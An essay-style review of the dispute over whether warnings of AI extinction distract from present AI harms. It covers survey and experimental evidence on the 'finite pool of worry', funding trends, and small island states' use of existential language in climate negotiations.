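Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, was blunter and called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker listed neglected harms, including biased algorithms, stolen data, exploited labour and the contribution of AI's resource consumption to "climate collapse". Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms, and equally reckless to ignore them. Popular Science reported both remarks in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. By August the general press was covering the dispute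 as a philosophical one. The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023) presented longtermism as the source of the "obsession with extinction", and critics were still making that charge in 2026.

### Harris on whose existence counts

US Vice President Kamala Harris (2023) took up the AI ethics complaint in the language of existential risk in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech she gave in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the British government's AI Safety Summit. She accepted that cyberattacks and bioweapons made with AI could endanger humanity's existence. She then described a pensioner who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased face recognition. She asked about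 the father, "is that not existential for his family?" She proposed that "AI safety" should cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole.

Kyle Whyte makes a similar argument when he objects to measuring catastrophe at the level of the species. Like Harris, he asks whose existence is at stake. But the end of a people's way of life fits Bostrom's original idea, a permanent loss of future prospects, better than a prison sentence does, because a court can overturn the sentence. If any ruinous harm counts as existential, the word no longer helps anyone set priorities. A longtermist could agree with Harris about the father and still count him as one person among billions.

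Harris said that governments "must manage all these dangers" and did not try to rank them. She announced a US AI Safety Institute to test models and an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies for work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. This counts against the strongest form of the displacement claim, since fear of extinction had helped bring about the summit and Harris used it to talk about face recognition. But she may have done so because critics had complained so loudly, in which case their complaint was useful even if it exaggerated the problem.

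Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's emphasis on extinction by pointing out that climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss or local air pollution. They suggest that international meetings naturally deal with global problems. But bias in AI also crosses borders. Jecker and colleagues cite research finding that the risk of discrimination is especially high when poorer countries use algorithms developed in richer ones.

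### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the Distraction Argument from popular sources such as newspaper interviews, a blog post and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. Their findings on its four supposed effects, in brief:

| Supposed effect | Does it exist? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; money could go to both kinds of problem |
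| Executives dominate policy debate | Partly; academics, politicians and others also signed the May statement | Unlikely; executives already had power and money | It could, but companies in every industry lobby for self-regulation |
| Companies steer debate to the future | Limited evidence; Google publicly apologised for biased images in 2024 | Doubtful; OpenAI allegedly stopped staff from warning regulators | It could, if companies played down present harm |
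| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not; California and the Biden administration also acted on present harm | Doubtful; California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle, if rules applied only to future systems |

The first row is their best argument. Investors had an obvious reason to be excited by ChatGPT, and nobody has shown that they would have spent less if Hinton had not spoken publicly about extinction. ChatGPT could have caused most of the boom and talk of extinction a little of it, but the people who make the charge need to provide evidence for that.

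Swoboda and colleagues are right that the May statement had many academic signatories. But the organisers began their list of notable names with the "CEOs of top AI labs". They evidently expected those names to influence readers, so the statement may have added to the influence that executives already had. This doesn't show that the executives used the statement to avoid regulation.

The third row is the weakest. Google's response to the biased images shows how a company behaves when a product embarrasses it in public, which may differ from what its lobbyists say in private. The whistleblowers' allegation against OpenAI doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can discourage its staff from reporting particular dangers while its chief executive warns about AI in general, as Sam Altman did when he signed the May statement. Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly that frightening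 people about AI would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it might well lead to more.

They also point to steady or growing interest in AI ethics, as measured by internet searches and funding for ethics organisations. This rules out a collapse in interest, but interest in AI of every kind was growing in 2023. Talk of extinction could still have displaced some ethics work that would otherwise have been done. Survey experiments come closer to testing this, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no such displacement in public concern.

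### Price on unlikely catastrophes

Swoboda and colleagues deal mainly with displacement. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that extinction deserves serious attention in the first place. He was replying to the *Nature* editorial, which had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". His rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

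Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the actual chance at about 1 in 100. Price thinks a technology that might kill eight billion people should be much safer than the shuttle. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit.

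Anyone who wants to dismiss the worry must therefore be extremely confident that it is mistaken, whereas those who want to investigate it need only show that it might be right. Price accuses *Nature*'s editors of ignoring this difference and of attacking the motives of the scientists who gave the warning. He is a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he is defending colleagues, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

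Applying the rule mechanically would set a safety standard that nobody could show any new technology met. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing seven astronauts amounts to 0.00007 expected deaths. With eight billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 114 trillion to keep expected deaths that low. Richards and colleagues make a related objection when they compare fear of rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.

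Price acknowledges the problem but argues that it doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities that worried experts give are "very far from tiny". If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is even roughly right, the argument doesn't depend on exotic reasoning, though someone who puts the chance at one in a billion has good reason to resist it. Price therefore disagrees with Richards and colleagues largely about how likely the disaster is.

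Price's rule justifies investigating a danger, and Richards and colleagues accept some investigation too, but the rule doesn't determine how much money to take from work on face recognition to pay for it. In the *Challenger* case, the alternative to taking the risk was a delayed launch, but when a government moves money from work on present harm to work on future danger, somebody like the father in Harris's speech may suffer. Price wants people to care about both kinds of risk, and calls the polarisation between the two groups "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

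### Jecker and colleagues on fairness

Jecker and colleagues agree that existential risk deserves attention, but they think it gets too much because it is dramatic. With no past cases to correct an exaggerated fear of rogue AI, a vivid story can hold the public's attention for a long time. Meanwhile, people neglect the question of who gains and who loses as societies come to depend on AI. Jecker and colleagues call for "justly transitioning" to such societies, which resembles the "just transition" that climate campaigners want for coal miners and others whose jobs depend on fossil fuels.

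Critics also doubt that the people who worry most about extinction can speak for humanity. Longtermists ask what is best for everyone who will ever live, but a 2022 *Time* article described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a university degree. Many moral traditions outside the West begin with a person's ties to family and community, and adding up benefits to strangers leaves those ties out. Bristow and colleagues report a harsher criticism, that wealthy people take extinction so seriously because it is the one harm from AI they can't expect to escape.

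Some of the evidence also counts against AI ethics. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics guidance documents, in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles and African and South American countries were not represented at all. The documents covered AI ethics in general and appeared well before the 2023 letters, so talk of extinction can't have caused that exclusion. Reducing such talk would not bring those countries into the discussion.

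Jecker and colleagues add that people who never exist because AI ended humanity have not been wronged. This is a serious objection to counting trillions of possible people, but it doesn't affect Price's argument, which depends only on the eight billion people already alive.

### Whether there was ever one community

Bender denies that AI ethics and AI safety were ever a single community, although people who want to reconcile the two camps often speak of a schism. Bristow and colleagues' account of the fields' origins supports her. AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, and many of the people now working in it joined to reduce existential risk. The two groups often had little to do with each other. Many authors now publish on both subjects, but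 this overlap does not show that the fields have a common origin.

If Bender is right, reconciliation can't mean returning to an earlier agreement. AI ethics researchers would also have reason to distrust an invitation to "reunite" if it meant accepting that extinction risk takes priority and that their subject is a branch of AI safety. A more modest aim would be for the two groups to support the same measure for different reasons. Bristow and colleagues find that both want stronger regulation and think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. In March 2023, Bender and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors wanted watermarks on AI-generated material, as did the signatories of the pause letter. The two groups could have campaigned together for these without agreeing about extinction.

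## Experiments on whether one worry displaces another

Swoboda and colleagues relied mostly on examples when they asked whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Climate psychologists have better evidence on a similar question because researchers were already measuring concern about warming when COVID-19 arrived. Two political scientists have also run experiments on AI. In most of these studies, people could take on a new worry without losing an old one, although they often gave the old one less attention. There is much less evidence about the effects on funding and law-making.

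### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber argues that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she used the idea to explain why concern about climate change dropped after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again during the economic collapse of 2008.

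The early evidence was weak. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, point out that the first experiment on the hypothesis had only 14 participants, all farmers. Those who saw a forecast of a very dry spring worried more than the others about the climate and less about risks such as political uncertainty. Ekinci and Van Lange also cite polls in which the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47 percent in 2006 to 35 percent in 2009. The recession may have caused the fall, but changes in what politicians were saying could also explain it.

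According to a rival theory, affect generalisation, worry about one threat spreads to others, so someone frightened by a virus becomes more likely to fear floods too. Reading about extinction from AI should therefore make people less concerned about biased hiring software if worry is finite, and more concerned if it spreads.

In Weber's hypothesis, worry about an immediate threat usually displaces worry about a distant one. AI ethics researchers fear the reverse, that worry about a speculative future danger will displace worry about a present one, but there is some reason to think the effect is weaker in that direction. In *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, Sotis (2023) applied equations that ecologists use for competing species to survey data from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. Growing worry about the economy often reduced worry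 about the environment, but growing worry about the environment often increased worry about the economy. Sotis describes a pyramid with economic worries at the bottom and environmental worries at the top, where the other worries grow at their expense. If fear of extinction by AI also belongs near the top, fear for jobs is more likely to displace it than the reverse.

### What the pandemic did to concern about the climate

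COVID-19 gave researchers a natural experiment, a sudden change that they did not arrange but could study much as if they had. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about the virus, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. This is evidence against the hypothesis, and Weber, its best-known proponent, co-wrote the paper.

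*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), a poster from an earlier stage of the project, drew on 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too. Worry about terrorism also rose with the number of COVID-19 cases, although terrorism is unrelated to the virus. People going through a bad month may report more worry about everything, but that would also be hard to reconcile with a fixed supply of worry.

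Attention to unemployment and the economy rose along with attention to the virus, presumably because lockdowns put people out of work. Something loosely similar could happen with AI, since a reader who comes to an article about extinction may go on to read about face recognition. But nobody thinks the danger of extinction causes wrongful arrests in the way that the pandemic caused unemployment.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, questioned the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, the second time after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. Respondents also became slightly more convinced that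 climate change was real and that people caused it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. They split almost evenly on which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK.

A panel like this is better than two separate polls because a change in the answers can't come from a change in who answered. But a third of the original respondents dropped out, and there was no comparison group of Britons unaffected by the pandemic. Extinction Rebellion's protests, the school strikes and the Australian wildfires also fell between the two surveys and could have raised concern about climate change, hiding a drop caused by the virus. Evensen and his co-authors doubt this, since few respondents had taken part in the protests. They suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool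 of worry over the previous decade. If so, the 2008 recession could have displaced concern about climate change even though the virus could not, and an unfamiliar worry such as algorithmic bias might be easier to displace.

Studies of the war in Ukraine found similar results. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compared surveys from January and autumn 2022 and found that fear of climate change rose in 19 EU member states after Russia's invasion. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 people in Ukraine. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, about 56 percent were highly worried about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with about 44 percent of those it had affected least. No earlier survey shows how worried the same people were before the war,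 so the difference may partly reflect some people's tendency to give high answers.

None of these researchers could randomly assign people to be afraid. Ekinci and Van Lange came closer by having 402 British adults read an article about either COVID-19 or the history of doors. The pandemic article made people more anxious but had no effect on their environmental behaviour or intentions. The experiment took place in May 2021, when one more article may have added little to people's existing fear of the pandemic.

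The results are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less when the message mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than when it dealt only with the climate. This result is closer to what AI ethics researchers fear, since people can stay worried about a problem but become less willing to have the government spend money on it.

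### Why attention and worry come apart

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, concluded instead from nearly 19 million tweets that the pandemic had reduced worry about climate change as well as attention to it. Tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). When COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, people tweeted less about the climate and expressed less fear and anger in those tweets, even after Smirnov and Hsieh allowed for natural disasters and the amount of media coverage. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the work to nearly 24 million tweets and found the same pattern, though it weakened in both 2021 and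 2022.

Facebook users also shared less about climate change. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) examined every link that Americans shared on the site between August 2019 and December 2020. The median daily share of links about climate change fell 80 percent, from 0.25 percent before late March 2020 to 0.05 percent over the following months. Sharing recovered briefly in the autumn, when wildfires were burning in the western states.

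A topic's share of all posts can fall just because people post more about something else. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI in a month, 10 of them about bias. After an open letter on extinction, it prints 200 in a month, 15 of them about bias. The share about bias has fallen from 10 to 7.5 percent, even though the number of articles about bias has risen. Spisak and his co-authors checked for this and found that the absolute number of climate links had also fallen, so the drop in share reflected a real loss of attention.

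It is harder to tell from social media whether worry also fell. If the most anxious people stopped tweeting about the climate while companies and newspapers carried on, the average tweet would become calmer without anybody worrying less. Spisak and colleagues distrust surveys because people may overstate their concern about climate change to sound good, and then do nothing about it.

Another weakness of surveys here is that the question itself brings up the subject. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues found that drawing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, can make it seem more frightening (CU Boulder, 2020). Someone who has not thought about warming for weeks may therefore sound worried as soon as a researcher asks about it. Both sets of findings could then be correct, because people could remain able to worry about the climate while fewer things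 in daily life remind them of it. That would still be a problem for campaigners, because politicians respond mostly to what voters raise without being asked.

The form of the question also affects the results, since respondents can rate every danger as very serious but can't rank every danger first. In a 2025 survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries, 31 percent named climate change among their top three concerns and 52 percent named war, according to Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips*. In the countries that had also taken part in 2022, climate change had fallen further behind the leading concern. Bruegel (2025) likewise reports that climate slipped to fourth among Europeans' priorities between 2020 and 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine and a surge in prices. Rankings resemble a government budget more closely than ratings do, since money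 spent on one thing is not available for another. But they can't distinguish a person who has stopped caring about the climate from one who now cares more about war.

### Headlines about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of this question for AI, in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. A second group saw five about present harm, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all the texts from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

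Hoes and Gilardi's first study, with 3,000 Americans, then asked participants only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so the second study, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. The third, with 4,800 Americans, asked all three questions.

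The table gives the average effect of reading about extinction, compared with reading nothing:

| Participants' rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
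| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Even if no headline had any effect, 69 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about three or four positive results by chance, so they corrected for this. After correction, both effects in the first study and the +0.25 in the third remained statistically significant. Headlines about extinction made people more afraid of extinction, and in the first study they also made people more concerned about present harm, as affect generalisation predicts.

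The −0.42 is the one result that supports the displacement claim made by critics of existential-risk framing. People who had just read about the end of humanity rated the impact of present harm somewhat lower, perhaps because a biased hiring decision looks small beside extinction. The result narrowly missed the corrected threshold (0.051 against 0.05), and it did not recur in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The third study deserves more weight, but another test would be useful. The article's title states flatly that extinction narratives "do not distract", whereas its results section reports no *consistent* evidence that they do. Hoes was also more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does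 not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means that everyone dies. The ten-point scale may have been too narrow to show the difference, or participants may not have taken the catastrophe literally. Most participants did not rank existential risk above present harm, the ranking AI ethics researchers object to, even after reading five headlines that encouraged it.

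These experiments are a limited test of the displacement claim. Reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for years of coverage. The control group had also lived through 2023, when extinction was in the news for months. If that coverage had already made the public care less about bias, it would have affected all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. Hoes and Gilardi also asked directly about present harm, so they measured worry, which had held up during the pandemic too. Participants did not have to choose which article to read or which problem to tackle first, so their ratings would not have shown displaced attention.

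The critics' main complaint is about institutions. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco companies that spread doubt about the dangers of smoking. AI companies, he argues, ward off regulation by flooding the debate with potential future risks. This could work even if the public remained just as worried about bias, provided that officials spent their time on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulation still open.

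### Messages that move people to act

Worry that leads to no action does little for people whom AI harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions that asked them to choose the most and least compelling of four messages.

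Messages about jobs did best, then those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and his co-authors suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Their search data are consistent with this. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the open letters of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

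One weakness is that the researchers are also campaigners. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI, and the paper recommends that strategy. But they take the risk of extinction seriously and address much of the paper to people in AI safety, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. A more serious weakness is that each theme had only three messages. One unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and better-written messages about extinction might have done better.

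The ranking gives AI ethics researchers little encouragement. Messages about inequality, the theme closest to the distribution claim, were also among those that people most often chose as least persuasive, and none of the six themes covered biased decisions or surveillance. The ranking was also relative, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. It shows that campaigners who lead with extinction may be missing a chance to interest the public in AI, but not that hearing about extinction makes anyone less willing to act on other harms.

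In the Seismic Foundation's earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Both AI camps could therefore gain more public attention from other subjects than from each other.

### Money, staff and legislators' time

Fear of extinction visibly affected the agenda of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. In the US Congress, by contrast, members introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference between June and November of that year. Introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one, however, so these bills are evidence of little more than interest.

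The foundations that pay for much AI ethics work kept funding it in 2023. In August, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to DAIR. These grants come to about $440,000 and $550,000 a year, up from about $110,000 and $330,000 a year under Ford's 2021 grants to the two groups. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have been considering these before the open letters appeared.

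Funding for AI safety has since grown quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, reports that Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. It also lists 2026 plans for $100 million from Macroscopic Ventures and $20 million to $40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though some of this may go to other causes. According to the bulletin, the field's largest funder is probably Coefficient Giving, whose AI fund listed 184 grants in 2025.

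The ten philanthropies in Harris's announcement did not say how many years their initial $200 million would cover, so comparing it with one year's spending by Longview would be misleading. A test for displacement would need yearly totals for both kinds of work from the same donors. Most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have given it to the Algorithmic Justice League. Ford would be a better test case because it already funded AI ethics and could have moved that money elsewhere.

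Much larger sums may be on the way. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth of that each year would provide about $37 billion, only part of which would go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) presents a model for estimating that part, based on how easily the owners can turn their shares into cash and which causes they choose. Even 1 percent of the $37 billion would be $370 million a year, nearly twice what the ten philanthropies promised in total.

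Money on that scale would strengthen the authority claim, since independent scrutiny of AI companies would depend on their value. It could also displace work on present harm even if no donor cut a grant. A computer scientist who could study either biased hiring software or loss of control over AI can take only one full-time job, and will find it easier to get paid to study loss of control.

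## Small island states and the language of survival

Most of the people who warn that AI threatens human existence are researchers and executives in rich countries. In climate politics, some of the people worst affected have themselves described the threat as existential. Since the early 1990s, small island states have argued that warming caused by other countries endangers their survival, and that those countries should cut their emissions and pay for the damage.

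### The insurance pool of 1991

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) formed in 1990 to bargain as a bloc in the first UN climate talks. Its first chair, Robert Van Lierop, was an American civil rights lawyer whom newly independent Vanuatu had recruited as its ambassador to the UN. He told the other negotiators that they could not wait for conclusive evidence of warming. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," he said, according to Carbon Brief's *Timeline*.

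In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), proposed that the new climate treaty include an International Insurance Pool for loss and damage from rising seas. "Loss and damage" refers both to climate harm that people fail to prevent, by cutting emissions or protecting themselves, and to the claim for compensation. Under the draft in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated Working Document* (1991), industrialised countries would have paid all the contributions. Half of each country's contribution would have been based on its share of the group's total national product, and half on its share of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in the previous year. A country with 40 percent of the product and 50 percent of the emissions would have paid 45 percent of the total.

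The formula came from a 1963 treaty on liability for nuclear accidents, and the pool was closer to liability than to ordinary insurance, since the islands would have paid no premiums. The formula combined ability to pay with responsibility for emissions. But it left out industrialised countries' emissions from earlier decades, which favoured countries like Britain that had industrialised first.

The draft protected the payers in other ways. They would have owed nothing for the first ten years, or after that until the sea had risen by an agreed amount. An island could have claimed only once sea level had passed agreed marks both globally and on its own coast. The pool's managers could also have considered whether the island might have avoided the loss, given how much money it had for protection. An island would have had to show that the sea caused its loss, but not whose emissions raised the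 sea, which is the hardest thing to prove in a climate lawsuit today.

Van Lierop told Gabbatiss (2023), in *The Carbon Brief Interview*, that the industrialised countries "didn't like that idea at all". The treaty governments signed in 1992 mentions insurance but not loss and damage.

### "1.5 to stay alive"

The islands had more success campaigning for a temperature limit. European ministers had settled on 2°C in 1996, but by 2009 more than 100 vulnerable countries wanted 1.5°C, according to Climate Analytics (2015). That September, Dessima Williams, Grenada's ambassador to the UN and the chair of AOSIS, described "1.5 to stay alive" as the alliance's mantra (press release in Solomon Times, 2009). The slogan helped bring African governments into the campaign. Archbishop Desmond Tutu warned that a goal of about 2°C would "condemn Africa to incineration" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2015). The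 difference between 1.5 and 2 degrees sounds technical to most people, and the slogan conveyed that some countries might not survive the extra half degree.

The Copenhagen summit of December 2009 still kept to 2°C. A year later, governments agreed to review whether the limit should be stricter, and in 2015 the experts they consulted found that the risk to small islands differed significantly between 1.5°C and 2°C. By the Paris summit that December, 106 countries had endorsed 1.5°C, according to Climate Home News' *A brief history of the 1.5C target*. Saudi Arabia objected, but the Paris Agreement committed governments to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, write that the lower figure surprised many observers and followed a long struggle led by AOSIS.

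It is hard to say how much of this the slogan achieved, because the coalition and the scientific evidence grew at the same time. Van Lierop's appeal to survival failed in 1991, but his proposal also asked rich countries to pay. In Paris, rich countries accepted the temperature goal but refused to take on the payments. The decision that accompanied the agreement states that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation.

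Tying survival to a single number also has a drawback, because anyone who took the slogan literally might conclude that it was too late to help once warming reached 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, thinks warming will more likely than not reach that level before 2040 even if emissions fall very fast. It also finds that harm grows with every increment of warming, so islands would still have a great deal to lose at 1.6°C. Some Pacific activists dislike being cast as doomed, and the Pacific Climate Warriors, a youth network, adopted the slogan "We are not drowning. We are fighting."

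### The loss and damage fund

In 2013 governments set up a body to study loss and damage and coordinate work on it, but gave it no money to hand out. They agreed to create a fund only in 2022, at the UN climate conference in Egypt, 31 years after Vanuatu's proposal. When Van Lierop heard the news, he thought, "It's about time." But the fund lacks the most important feature of his pool, which would have levied contributions by formula. Governments give to the fund voluntarily, on the stated understanding that they are not admitting liability.

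Its finances are small next to the harm:

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged by late 2025 | roughly $800 million |
| Paid in by late 2025 | about half of that |
| Available for the first projects in 2026 | $250 million |
| Requested for those projects | up to $3 billion |
| Paid out on requests by November 2026 | apparently nothing |
| Estimated need in developing countries | $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030 |

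The figures for the first projects come from Eco-Business' *Loss and damage fund faces US$2.8bn gap as first projects move ahead*. The widely cited estimate of need is by the economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino. It depends heavily on assumptions about growth and warming, but even at the low end, governments' total pledges would have covered about one day of need.

The evidence that the fund had not yet paid for anything is indirect. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, New Zealand called it "premature" to give the fund further guidance before it had approved its first requests. After floods devastated the Bhote Koshi valley in Nepal and China in late August, the fund's board had called an extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million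 to test accepting a request outside the usual schedule. China wanted a deadline for a permanent system of fast payments, so that the next disaster would not require another special meeting. The European Union called such instructions micromanagement, and the final text refers to the idea only indirectly.

The poorest countries also asked for a sentence calling on developed countries to make new grants. The first compromise only recognised the importance of "adequate and predictable resources", and even that was gone by the end. Hong writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and clearly takes their side. Still, the drafts show that the islands are far from getting the mandatory contributions they asked for in 1991.

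### What the court said

Pacific law students, frustrated with negotiations, proposed asking the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, what the law already requires. Vanuatu's government took up their idea, as Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) recounts. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the court what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what the legal consequences are if they cause significant harm. The judges replied unanimously on 23 July 2025 in an advisory opinion, which the United Nations published. Advisory opinions are not binding, although the treaties they interpret are.

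The judges noted that some countries feared for "the very existence of their State". They wrote of an "urgent and existential threat" and, near the end, of "an existential problem of planetary proportions" that imperils all forms of life. They used existential language about both particular countries and life on Earth, without estimating the probability of losing either.

This language has little legal effect. The word "existential" does not appear in the court's formal conclusions, which rest on treaties, human rights and customary law (rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law). The seriousness of the threat does matter to how much care states must take, which the judges called a "stringent" standard. They found that:

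- states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their control from causing significant harm to the climate;
- parties to the Paris Agreement must prepare national plans that, taken together, are capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C;
- states must cooperate, and richer ones must help with technology and money;
- a state that breaches these duties may have to stop, promise not to repeat the breach, and make full reparation.

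In 2015, countries agreed to pursue efforts towards the 1.5°C limit, and ten years later the court treated it as the goal against which to judge national plans.

Reparation will be much harder to get. The injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between another state's wrongful act and its own damage. The judges accepted that this link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution, but said a claimant could still establish it in a particular case. They cited IPCC figures showing that developed countries produced 57 percent of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4 percent. Such shares help decide who should contribute to a common pool, but they don't prove that one country's emissions destroyed a particular harbour.

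The court also held that a state that loses one of its defining elements, such as its territory, does not "necessarily" lose its statehood. It also does not have to redraw its maritime boundaries as the coast retreats, so a submerged country might keep its fishing grounds. This protection is valuable, but it separates the survival of the state from the survival of the place. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has a treaty with Australia that lets up to 280 of them move there each year. At that rate, moving everyone would take about 36 years. Tuvalu's people and its legal personality could all survive while the country they grew up in disappeared, and a ranking of dangers by expected deaths would not count that loss.

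### After the opinion

In February 2026 Vanuatu introduced a draft resolution to put the opinion into effect. The draft demanded full compensation, according to PINA's *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). The United States pressed Vanuatu to withdraw it. On 20 May the General Assembly adopted a resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran were among those that voted against it. The UN news service's summary of the resolution, carried by allAfrica (2026), lists duties to limit emissions, honour existing pledges and protect human rights, but no demand for compensation.

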